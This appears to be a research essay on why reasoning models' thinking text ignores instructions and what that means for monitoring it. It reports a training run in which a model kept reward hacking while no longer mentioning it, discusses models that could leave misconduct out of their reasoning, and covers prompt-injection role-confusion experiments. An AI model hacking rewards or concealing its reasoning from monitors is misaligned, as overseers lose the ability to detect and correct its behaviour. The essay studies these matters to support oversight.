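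In March 2026, OpenAI described an ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the thinking text of its frontier models. It also said it would report how well each frontier model follows instructions about its thinking text when it released the model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded thinking text in some reinforcement learning runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses found no clear loss of *monitorability*, meaning how well an observer can detect particular aspects of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this, judging that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. Even so, a developer's intention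 to leave a model's thinking text alone does not guarantee that the text is untouched.

Some researchers go further and argue that every Claude model has in effect had substantial training on its thinking text, and that the text is readable as a result. Their main reason is *spillover*. The same weights produce the thinking text and the response, so when training makes clear, helpful English more likely in responses, part of the change carries over to the thinking text. Inheritance could add to the effect. A developer may teach a new model to think by having it imitate an older model's thinking text, and the new model then starts with whatever had spilled over into the old one.

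Bhaskar and colleagues provide an extreme case of inheritance. They wanted examples of thinking text from Google's Gemini but couldn't access that text, so they asked Gemini to write simulated thinking traces before its answers and trained their own models to imitate them. Those models' thinking text is therefore modeled on text that Gemini wrote for a reader.

Skeptics of the spillover argument reply that models from many developers write thinking text close to ordinary English, and that the odd, repetitive thinking text of OpenAI's o3 is the exception. They think the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning may matter more than hidden pressure during it. They also complain that no observation can count against the argument if strange thinking text is attributed to the absence of training pressure and readable thinking text to its presence. A controlled comparison would settle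 more than reading more transcripts. Researchers could train only one of two copies of a model on responses with a distinctive style, then measure how much of that style appears in each copy's thinking text.

Spillover poses a problem for the register hypothesis. If training on responses can change the tone and grammar of thinking text, the habit of following instructions should carry over too. Perhaps some of it does, or perhaps tone carries over more easily than compliance. Clear English is useful in nearly every conversation, so a model can learn it by making certain words and constructions more likely everywhere. Compliance depends on the prompt, so the model has to apply a rule it has just read to a kind of text in which it has rarely had to apply one.

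### What happens when training reaches thinking text

DeepSeek's R1-Zero received the same reward whether it reasoned in English, in Chinese or in a mixture, and mixtures became common. That reward and the base model's training on large amounts of text in both languages are enough to explain the mixing. It need not be a sign of a private register, even though bilingual people also mix languages in their private notes.

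For R1, DeepSeek added its language reward, *L*, which is the share of words in the intended language. Even a small reward can have a large effect, because the method compares attempts within a group. If four attempts all reach the right answer and only the answer is rewarded, all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If *L* is added, with values of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the total rewards become 2, 2, 1.8 and 1.6, with a mean of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 0.166, and the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Since the answers are tied, these advantages depend only on the language of the thinking text. The model can therefore still learn to keep to one language from math questions it already answers correctly every time.

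This consistency slightly reduced the model's performance. In the notation used above, *p*₁ was slightly lower than *p*₀, so a reward for the answer alone would not have removed the mixing and might even have encouraged it. DeepSeek had to reward the feature directly, and the model then learned it.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to follow instructions about its thinking text, using corrected examples of its own work. They added randomly chosen ReasonIF-style instructions to prompts from an existing collection and had the model answer them. Most of its thinking texts broke the instructions, so the researchers corrected them. A program put the text in capitals, deleted its commas, converted it to JSON or added the disclaimer. GPT-4o translated texts that were in the wrong language and shortened those that were too long. After these corrections, 95% of the thinking texts complied.

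| gpt-oss-20b | Before | After 238 examples | After 953 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in thinking text | 11% | 27% | 44% |
| Accuracy of answers | 77% | 73% | 68% |

The corrected notes still read as notes, with the same clipped sentences and no addressee. Yet compliance with the instruction about capitals rose from zero to 35% after the first 238 examples, or about 40 for each type of instruction. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model a new skill. It probably could already write in capitals and learned that the instruction applied to its thinking text. This strongly supports the explanation that models fail because training never covered compliance there. The weaker form of the register hypothesis, in which register matters only where training has left a gap, is compatible with the result but isn't needed to explain it.

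The gains were uneven. After the same 238 examples, compliance rose from zero to only 9% for JSON and 14% for the disclaimer, even though every training example of these two types was correct. Compliance with word limits fell at first and rose above its starting level, to 38%, only with the longer training. Interference cannot explain the low score for the disclaimer, so the model may be losing track of the instruction before it reaches the end.

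Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, since their training prompts differed from the test questions. Interference between solving the problem and obeying the rule may also have contributed. In the training examples, the model had reasoned under no effective restriction, and a program imposed the rule afterward. The examples therefore never showed the model doing both at once, as it had to on the test.

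In METR's experiments of April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian found that a small amount of similar training improved compliance with instructions about thinking text, including instructions that were not in the training data.

Developers have left this gap open, though it is easy to narrow, mainly for safety reasons. A training run at Google illustrates the concern. A penalty meant to discourage *reward hacking*, in which a model takes shortcuts that satisfy the grader without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the thinking text, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them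 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the thinking text would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the thinking text, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. Google still cites it as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

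The result also explains why OpenAI treats low compliance in thinking text as good news. Its test includes several instructions to avoid particular words while reasoning. A model that can do this on request might also be able to leave out evidence of misconduct. Developers who rely on thinking text for oversight therefore have a reason not to reward compliance there, and the lack of reward is partly deliberate.

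Direct training need not make thinking text less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for thinking text that is informative about its own output. They measure this by *mutual information*, which for thinking text *Z* and output *Y* is

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who has read the thinking text. The reward needs no labels and no monitor, so it does not single out any topic that the model could learn to avoid mentioning. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose thinking text earlier training had made less revealing, and monitorability improved in all of them. It also improved the ability of monitors to predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged thinking text.

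Google's penalty discouraged models from mentioning a shortcut, while Bakker and Anwar's reward encourages them to include anything that would help predict the output. Their method doesn't require a particular style, so terse notes can score well if they make the output predictable. But the thinking text does have to contain what somebody else would need to know, as writing for a reader does. If their models also turned out to follow more instructions while thinking, that would give some support to the version of the register hypothesis that depends on the recipient.

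### When reinforcement learning increases control

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase a model's compliance with instructions about its thinking text. This challenges the account so far, which suggests that rewards for answers weaken a model's control over its thinking text and that only direct training restores it. They also studied how pretraining and model architecture affect this compliance, and how all four factors affect a model's ability to reason without any thinking text.

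Despite the apparent contradiction, this result and the tenfold fall that OpenAI had reported in March can both be true if the effect depends on how the model is trained. The Olmo model in the earlier experiment was trained only on mathematics. Broader reinforcement learning would reward following instructions in many kinds of response, and that skill could partly carry over to thinking text. Model-generated data affects thinking text more directly. When a new model learns to imitate an older one's output, the choice of examples shapes its thinking text as surely as grading would, as with the Olmo team's filters. A developer who never grades thinking text during reinforcement learning may therefore still have selected its style beforehand through the choice of examples.

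Results from recent models also fit a variable effect better than a steady decline. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that compliance on OpenAI's test rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI seemed unsure why. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its thinking text than any current model, and that Gemini models generally had more than OpenAI's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar trend in AISI's testing, with newer models better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked.

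These findings rule out a simple version of the register hypothesis's first step, in which reinforcement learning always moves thinking text away from the assistant's habits. They do not show whether register still matters after training with a particular recipe. Broad training might raise compliance by making thinking text read more like a reply, as the hypothesis would predict, or it might raise compliance in text that still reads like private notes, in which case register was not the obstacle. OpenAI's results and Cheng's comparison concern compliance, not style, so they cannot decide between these possibilities. Researchers would have to measure both at several points during the same training run to see whether compliance rises as thinking text becomes more like a reply.

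Wang and colleagues' other main finding suggests that outcome-only training could put less pressure on compliance without any change of register. They found that models reason better without thinking text when their base models have lower perplexity, which means that the base models predict text more accurately. A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down depends less on the exact wording of its thinking text, so it should lose fewer right answers when commas are banned. The difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ would then shrink, and the pressure on compliance would shrink with it.

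## Does thinking text resemble base-model text or inner monologue?

The first two steps of the register hypothesis describe thinking text as something like working notes, addressed to nobody. That description combines two claims, that thinking text is close to what the base model would have written and that it is a monologue, with one speaker and no listener. People who worry that thinking text will become unreadable often add a third claim, that it is turning into a new dialect. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and the first and third are in tension. A base model learns mostly from human writing, so it should assign low probability to text in a truly new dialect.

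### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure closeness to the base model with perplexity. For a text *Y* of *T* tokens that follows a prompt *x*, the perplexity under a model *m* is

*PPL*ₘ(*Y* | *x*) = exp( −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *P*ₘ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ).

The model assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The formula averages the logarithms of those probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result.

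Suppose a model gives the three tokens "Wait", a comma and "no" probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A second model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 on the same text, so perplexity depends on which model does the scoring. A text can also be predictable because it repeats itself or copies out the question, so perplexity alone is weak evidence about its style.

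### What reinforcement learning keeps from the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a seven-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems. Each model wrote 16 solutions to each of two problems from the 2024 AIME competition, and the base model was used to measure the perplexity of every solution. The trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the base model's own solutions, which means the trained model wrote what the base model was already most likely to write.

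Two problems are weak evidence for a general claim about style. The paper has broader evidence about ability. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

The low perplexity can also be explained by the trained model's choice of next token, which was much less varied than the base model's at the same sampling settings. On one set of competition problems, its entropy (a measure of that variety) was 0.22, against roughly 0.47 for the base model. A model that nearly always picks a likely token will produce text with low perplexity in any register.

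The base model's own solutions read more like replies than private notes. Yue and colleagues print two correct ones, and both would pass as a tutor's explanation. One starts "To solve this problem, we need to determine" and continues under numbered headings. The other reaches a negative number of residents, followed by a remark that this is impossible and a complete sentence proposing to re-evaluate the problem. The prompt may have encouraged this style, since the template for this family of models opens by describing a helpful assistant, but the text still came straight from a base model.

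*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity to track how well the base model and the model being trained predict each other's solutions. Over training, the model's new solutions became more predictable to the base model, while the base model's original solutions, including the correct ones, became less predictable to the trained model. Training had narrowed the output to a small part of what the base model could write.

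That narrowing can change the style. The Qwen models in this experiment started out solving some problems in code and others in prose. During training, prose steadily replaced code on a science benchmark called Minerva, even though code had been more accurate there. Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the training problems, where prose had done better at the start. So reinforcement learning can move a model into a different register by favoring one of the styles the base model already had, and the favored style can spread to problems it doesn't suit.

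In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They first used the reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences of its thinking text into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category they found a *steering vector*, a direction that can be added to the base model's internal activity to make that behavior more likely. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's internal activity determines a category, and the matching vector steers the base model toward that behavior.

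Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closed. For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, it closed about 76% of the gap on average, with steering on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. On a set of school word problems, the largest of these models solved 97.2%, its base model 69.5%, and the hybrid 95.5%. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random directions of the same size, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

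The hybrid closed only 11% of the gap for four models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. For one of them, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it closed 15% to 22%, depending on the test. A Qwen model of the same size, also trained on R1's output, was among those that showed the compliance gap in ReasonIF. If the low recovery means that imitation taught these models new ways of reasoning, then a model doesn't need to be close to its base model to show a compliance gap. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure could also reflect a weakness in the method.

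Accuracy is an indirect guide to register because a hybrid can reach the right answer in quite different words. The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model to decide when to steer. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can already carry out the reasoning steps, but weaker evidence about how it would phrase them.

### The word "Okay"

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured where in a solution base and trained models differ. They gave both models the same solutions, written by the trained model, and compared their next-token predictions at each position. The predictions differed most at the first two positions and stayed close after that.

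In the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the important opening is a period and a blank line followed by "Okay". Reinforcement learning raised its probability from 0.14 to 0.65. When Wang and colleagues supplied this opening to the base model without further training, the model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

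In a solution of 1,000 tokens, raising the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65 lowers the perplexity of the whole text by only about 0.15%. A model can therefore look almost identical to its base model when measured by perplexity, yet differ in how it chooses the opening, which sets the course of the rest of the solution.

"Okay" has this effect because of the training data. In the model-written thinking text used in Olmo 3's midtraining, 83% of the samples began with "Okay". To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a ten-billion-token version of the data and repeated the midtraining. Starting a solution with "Chicken" then produced 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% before the edit. In one case before the edit, that opening had led the model to write an unrelated problem about chicken nuggets.

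Thinking text is therefore "base-like" in a model like Olmo 3 partly because the developers had already trained the base model on thinking text. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states with those that various training documents produce. The states moved toward those for synthetic thinking text after "Okay" and toward those for expository mathematics after "To", as in "To solve this". Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of the solutions that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To". None of the sizable shifts were toward documents from ordinary pretraining.

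A recent base model can therefore solve a problem in several registers, and at least one of them comes from earlier reasoning models. Older models, or models trained on a different mix of data, may behave differently. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama 3.1.

### The missing comparison

Under the hypothesis, thinking text is closer to the base model than the response is. Yue, Nguyen and their colleagues don't test this. They score whole solutions without separating the thinking from the response. They also compare a base model with a version trained to solve problems, when the relevant comparison is with a model trained as an assistant.

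A proper test needs two texts and two scorers. The texts are the thinking text and the response from the same output. The scorers are a base model and an assistant built on that base by training on dialogues that contain no thinking text. Here is how the result might look, with invented numbers:

| Text | Perplexity under base model | Perplexity under assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking text | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.83 |
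| Response | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.67 |

The first column of numbers alone would be weak evidence, since thinking text could score lower just because it repeats itself. Repetition should lower the perplexity under both models, though, so dividing one perplexity by the other removes most of its effect. In this example, the thinking text fits the base model relatively better and the response fits the assistant relatively better, as the hypothesis predicts. If the assistant's perplexity on the response were 4.8 instead, both ratios would be 0.83. The thinking text would still have the lower perplexity under the base model, but relative to the assistant, it would fit the base model no better than the response does.

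Three problems could distort the test's results. A response largely repeats conclusions from the thinking text, so it becomes artificially predictable if the thinking text comes before it in the scorer's input. Each text should therefore be scored with only the question before it. The thinking text also includes failed attempts that the response omits. Researchers could control for this difference in content by having a model write up one finished solution twice, once as notes and once as an explanation. Finally, the base model should be a checkpoint from before midtraining, or the test will partly measure how much synthetic thinking text the developers used. This is feasible with Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute has released intermediate checkpoints.

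### Monologue or conversation

In the main study of whether thinking text is a monologue, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models simulate a conversation among several points of view. They collected thinking text from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems, and step-by-step reasoning on the same problems from assistant models without special training in reasoning. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviors: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

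R1's texts were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions with answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built on the same base model. They were also 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. QwQ differed even more from its assistant counterpart, by 46, 38 and 34 points on the same three measures, and was 29 points more likely to contain a conflict. These figures control for text length and compare the models on identical problems. The assistants mostly gave information and opinions without asking for any, so by this measure their text was more like a monologue than the reasoning models' text was.

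The conversational style also seems to help. In a smaller model trained on R1's output, Kim and colleagues amplified an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four behaviors became more common. In another experiment, they rewarded a small base model only for correct answers and formatting, and it began to question and contradict itself more often. Training it first on dialogues between invented characters sped up its learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a copy first trained on monologues.

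It's less clear that these behaviors amount to a conversation. Kim and colleagues count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, and "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" as a question with an answer. A person doing sums alone might write both. To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual number. This shows that the judge can distinguish between different numbers of speakers, but every debate had at least two, so the test leaves open whether the judge would recognize one person arguing with themselves.

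Published commentary on the study raises other doubts. The judge also gave each "perspective" a personality profile, and the debates provide no check on those scores. Amplifying the surprise feature might improve reasoning and produce conversational phrases without one causing the other. According to the same commentary, the pattern is real and probably helps, but a model could produce it by learning useful turns of phrase, with nothing inside it that corresponds to separate speakers. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a simulated group or a simulated mind that imagines one.

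This matters less for the register hypothesis than it first seems to, because a text can be full of questions and replies without being addressed to the user. Fernyhough's expanded inner speech is also conversational. People shift toward it on hard tasks, and Kim and colleagues similarly found most of these behaviors more often on harder problems.

The finding does rule out a loose version of step 2, in which having any addressee is enough to trigger compliance. R1's thinking text asks and answers many questions, so under that version it should follow instructions well, but in ReasonIF it never used capitals or JSON when told to. "Addressed to nobody" therefore has to mean "not addressed to the person who gave the instruction".

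### Unusual vocabulary

The best-known evidence for a new dialect comes from OpenAI's o3. Its thinking text contains strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and uses words like "overshadow", "marinade" and "parted" in ways that make little sense to a reader. Researchers who tested the model for covert misbehavior found "overshadow" there up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, and more often on science questions than in the misbehavior tests.

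Later OpenAI models show some of the same patterns. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include several words that o3 often uses. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the tokens in its reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of these foreign words fit the surrounding English sentences, and they became more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

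Researchers disagree about what this means. Some think that word meanings drift by default under outcome-only training because nothing keeps them fixed. They compare this drift to personal notes that gradually become unreadable to everyone else. Their best evidence is a version of o3 from before its safety training. It produced far fewer of the meaningless repetitions, which suggests that those came from the safety training, but it still used familiar words in new senses.

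Others see the style of o3's thinking text as an accident of one company's methods, since some more capable models write in something close to ordinary English. If OpenAI trained its later models on o3's output, the vocabulary they share counts as only one piece of evidence. The repetitions also look useless. In one case, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on.

The thinking text of DeepSeek V3.2 supports the second group, at least for that model. On logic puzzles, it starts in fairly complete sentences and later loses verbs and even spaces. The abbreviations don't save tokens. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens where the full word takes one, and a 92-token passage in this shorthand came to 89 tokens with the words spelled out. This counts against the idea that the shorthand is the start of a compressed language, which could have developed because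 DeepSeek penalized long outputs in training. The model also sometimes slips into Chinese, and at least once it wrote a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make that mistake when typing on a phonetic keyboard, so the model presumably learned it from text that people typed in a hurry.

These are a few hand-picked passages from one model, but they fit the register hypothesis well, because they are much easier to explain as an imitation of human notes than as a new language. If note-like style causes non-compliance, V3.2 should break more rules in the clipped later part of its thinking text than in the fuller early part. The same decline would occur if the instruction's influence faded with distance, so researchers would have to compare clipped and full passages at the same distance from the instruction.

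o3's vocabulary is a poor fit with the claim that thinking text resembles base-model text, because no base model would expect "overshadow" at 60,000 times its normal rate. Nor does the compliance gap depend on it. ReasonIF found the gap in DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, whose thinking text is mostly plain English.

### From base-like to non-compliant

The hypothesis predicts that thinking text is closer to base-model text than responses are. Even if the missing comparison confirmed this, it would explain low compliance only if base models didn't behave like assistants, and they often do.

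Base models can refuse harmful requests, a typical assistant habit that many researchers assumed models learn entirely in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just failing to answer. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so they probably missed some.

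One explanation is that recent pretraining data contains a lot of chatbot output. Commenters on the post added that developers filter such data for safety and, in Qwen's case, mix in examples of instructions. But one of the three models, the first LLaMA, was trained on web data collected before ChatGPT's release, and it also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and in some it claimed not to understand. The assistant habit may therefore have more than one source in pretraining.

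The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Kissane and colleagues labeled the two sides of the conversation as user and assistant, which strongly suggested what kind of document the base models were continuing. In a follow-up test with only these labels, Pythia, an older base model whose training data is public, refused 13% of the harmful requests. With an added opening sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though some of the refusals were again claims not to understand.

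Declining to help with a crime is different from leaving out commas, and these results don't measure how well base models follow formatting instructions. They do show that a base model's behavior depends on the kind of document it is continuing. If *k* stands for a kind of document, the probability that a base model complies with an instruction is

*P*(*C* | *I*) = Σₖ *P*(*k* | context) *P*(*C* | *I*, *k*).

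Suppose there are only two kinds of text: assistant transcripts, in which instructions are followed 90% of the time, and private notes, in which they are followed 5% of the time. If the context makes a transcript 80% likely, the model follows instructions 73% of the time. If the context makes notes 80% likely, the same base model follows them 22% of the time. Showing that thinking text is close to base-model text therefore doesn't establish the two things the register hypothesis requires, that thinking text resembles private notes in particular and that instructions are rarely followed in such notes.

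Resemblance to thinking text doesn't determine how a base model will behave. Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 base model 200 unsafe requests and supplied the first tokens of each reply. When the reply began with a period, a blank line and "Okay", the model considered the request before answering, and 0.2% of its replies were harmful. When it began with "Okay" and a comma, the model often started giving instructions immediately, and 42.4% of its replies were harmful. Both openings moved the model's internal states toward the synthetic thinking text.

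Researchers could test the link directly using OpenAI's experiment with Olmo 3, in which compliance fell during reinforcement learning on mathematics. They could compute the two perplexity ratios for several checkpoints from that training. If the hypothesis is right, compliance should fall as the thinking text becomes more like base-model text, and it should fall further if the text comes to resemble notes than if it comes to resemble textbook prose.

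## What template markers do, and what writing style does

In a reasoning model's ordinary output, thinking markers and note-like wording appear together. The model writes clipped remarks about the user between the markers, then addresses the user in full sentences after them. If thinking text fails to trigger the habit of compliance, either the markers or the wording could be responsible. Researchers can find out which only by separating the two, for example by removing the markers or putting them around a different kind of text. The answer determines whether recasting would have to change the markers, the wording or both.

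### How a role probe works

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a model assigns to each token. The roles are those a chat template labels: system instructions, user messages, thinking text, responses and tool output. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Ye and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates a token's role from its activation.

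Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the markers of a different role, which produced 1,250 sequences. The five copies have the same words, so the probe can tell them apart only by what the markers do to the activations. In real conversations, user messages are often questions and thinking text usually reads like analysis, so a probe trained on conversations could have learned to recognize questions and analysis instead of the effect of the markers.

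The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For an activation *h*, it gives role *r* the probability

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for thinking text "CoTness". A plainer name is the *reasoning score*, and the user score and response score work the same way. The probabilities add up to 100%, so a high reasoning score means that the activation fits thinking text better than it fits the other roles. It might not fit any of them very well.

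A token's position could also have revealed its role, because in many templates the response comes after a block of thinking text. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the other roles. They trained the probes without any conversations, and accepted a probe only if it also worked on new web text and on real conversations.

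### One conversation, three sets of markers

Ye and colleagues' most detailed example is a two-turn conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. Each turn contains a question, a passage of thinking text and a response. The thinking text is terse ("Must keep it a few sentences, maybe bullet points"), and the first response offers the user a "beginner-friendly cheat sheet".

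The researchers scored every token three times: with the correct markers, with all markers removed, and with the whole conversation inside a single pair of user markers. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

| Text | Score for | Correct markers | No markers | All in user markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking text | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Responses | response | 96% | 92% | 92% |
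| User's messages | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With the correct markers, the responses had an average reasoning score of only 5%, so the model represented them very differently from thinking text. The difference hardly depended on the markers. Thinking text inside user markers still had a reasoning score of 85% and a user score of 2%.

The probe had learned only how markers affect activations, yet it recognized thinking text that had no markers. Ye and colleagues conclude that markers and writing style activate the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. "Style" here covers more than wording, because removing the markers leaves the subject matter and the order of the passages unchanged. A passage that plans an answer and appears between the question and that answer would be recognizable as planning in almost any style.

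In another test, Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by having a language model imitate gpt-oss-20b's thinking text, then rewrite the imitations with particular features changed but the argument kept. The original imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%. Turning the clipped syntax into ordinary prose lowered it to 42%, replacing the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65%, and replacing "we" and "us" lowered it only to 75%. A full rewrite in plain language lowered it to 20%.

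The two features that most affect the score, clipped syntax and the phrase "The user", match the two halves of the register hypothesis. Vygotsky described clipped syntax in inner speech, which is private, and "The user" suggests that the writer is not addressing the user.

Markers and wording can't be fully separated, though. In gpt-oss-20b, thinking text starts immediately after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it, which makes it a different token from "The" with a space. Only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score. The model had learned to associate thinking text with a detail of wording that the template creates.

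### Results from other models

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale with 200 conversations and four models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. They kept the users' messages from existing collections but had each model write its own responses, so the test used that model's own style. They then wrapped each conversation in tool markers, which should have made everything look like data from a website or program.

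| Model | User score of user messages: correct markers | In tool markers | Response score of responses: correct markers | In tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The wrong markers lowered every score by 2 to 12 percentage points, but no score fell close to zero. In these models, markers have a small effect on text that already has a recognizable style.

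These results cover user messages and responses, not thinking text. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), a less formal write-up by the same researchers, reports that a linear probe could separate user messages from responses in every model tested, but could separate thinking text less often. The separation was unusually clear in gpt-oss-20b, so the figures of 85%, 83% and 85% come from two short passages in a model that suits the method especially well.

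The balance between markers and style also varies between models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written particular parts of a conversation. All the models used both the content of a message and the structure around it, but some relied more on content and others more on structure. A recast that works on one model by changing the style might need new delimiters to work on another.

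### What the probes mean for the hypothesis

The register hypothesis requires a model to represent thinking text and responses differently, because otherwise it could not apply a habit to only one of them. gpt-oss-20b does represent them differently, and it also showed a compliance gap in ReasonIF. A stronger test would compare models. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should tend to be wider in models that separate the two kinds of text more clearly.

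The probes also suggest that moving a delimiter may have little effect by itself. If gpt-oss-20b wrote the same terse notes after the marker that opens the response, it might still represent them as thinking text. That would count against the explanation based on missing rewards, at least the version in which the closing marker signals that instructions now apply, because moving the text past the marker should then be enough.

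Ye and colleagues put thinking text inside user markers and responses inside user or tool markers, but they report no test of the case that matters most for recasting, which is a polite, complete explanation between thinking markers. Those markers might have more influence than the others because they surround text that the model writes itself. *A Theory of Prompt Injection* offers some support for this, reporting that most Claude models can write their whole response as thinking text and that the reasoning tags alone then change its structure and quality. It gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

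### Does the probed feature cause behavior?

A probe can show that a model represents two texts differently, but not that the difference affects the model's behavior. The paper's main security result is that attacks that hide instructions in text a model reads succeed more often when the model misidentifies the source of that text. But this is a correlation, and style could change the probe's score and the model's behavior separately.

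In August 2026, Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction as the originals. He then tried to establish the cause by changing the model's activations without changing the text. He used 16 prompts, each written in two styles. The model went along with a request it should have refused for 75% of the prompts in one style and 25% in the other.

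In a first test, steering the activations along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score as intended but didn't change the behavior. When both versions had a score of about 93%, the model still went along with 75% of one and 25% of the other. This seemed to show that the score was only a by-product and didn't cause the behavior.

A control experiment undermined that conclusion. Mogford built another direction from the difference between prompts that had succeeded and prompts the model had refused, which should have changed the behavior if any direction could. It moved one rate only from 25% to 19%, a difference of one prompt, and the other only from 75% to 62%, a difference of two. His steering was evidently too weak to reveal a cause even if there was one.

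Next, he replaced the activations for one version of the text with those for the other. This cut the higher rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the role feature was responsible.

Two other observations made Mogford lean toward the by-product explanation. About 95% of the difference between the activations for the two styles lay outside the directions the probe uses. Among prompts written in the same style, the score no longer predicted what the model would do. He considers neither observation decisive, and he tested only one model.

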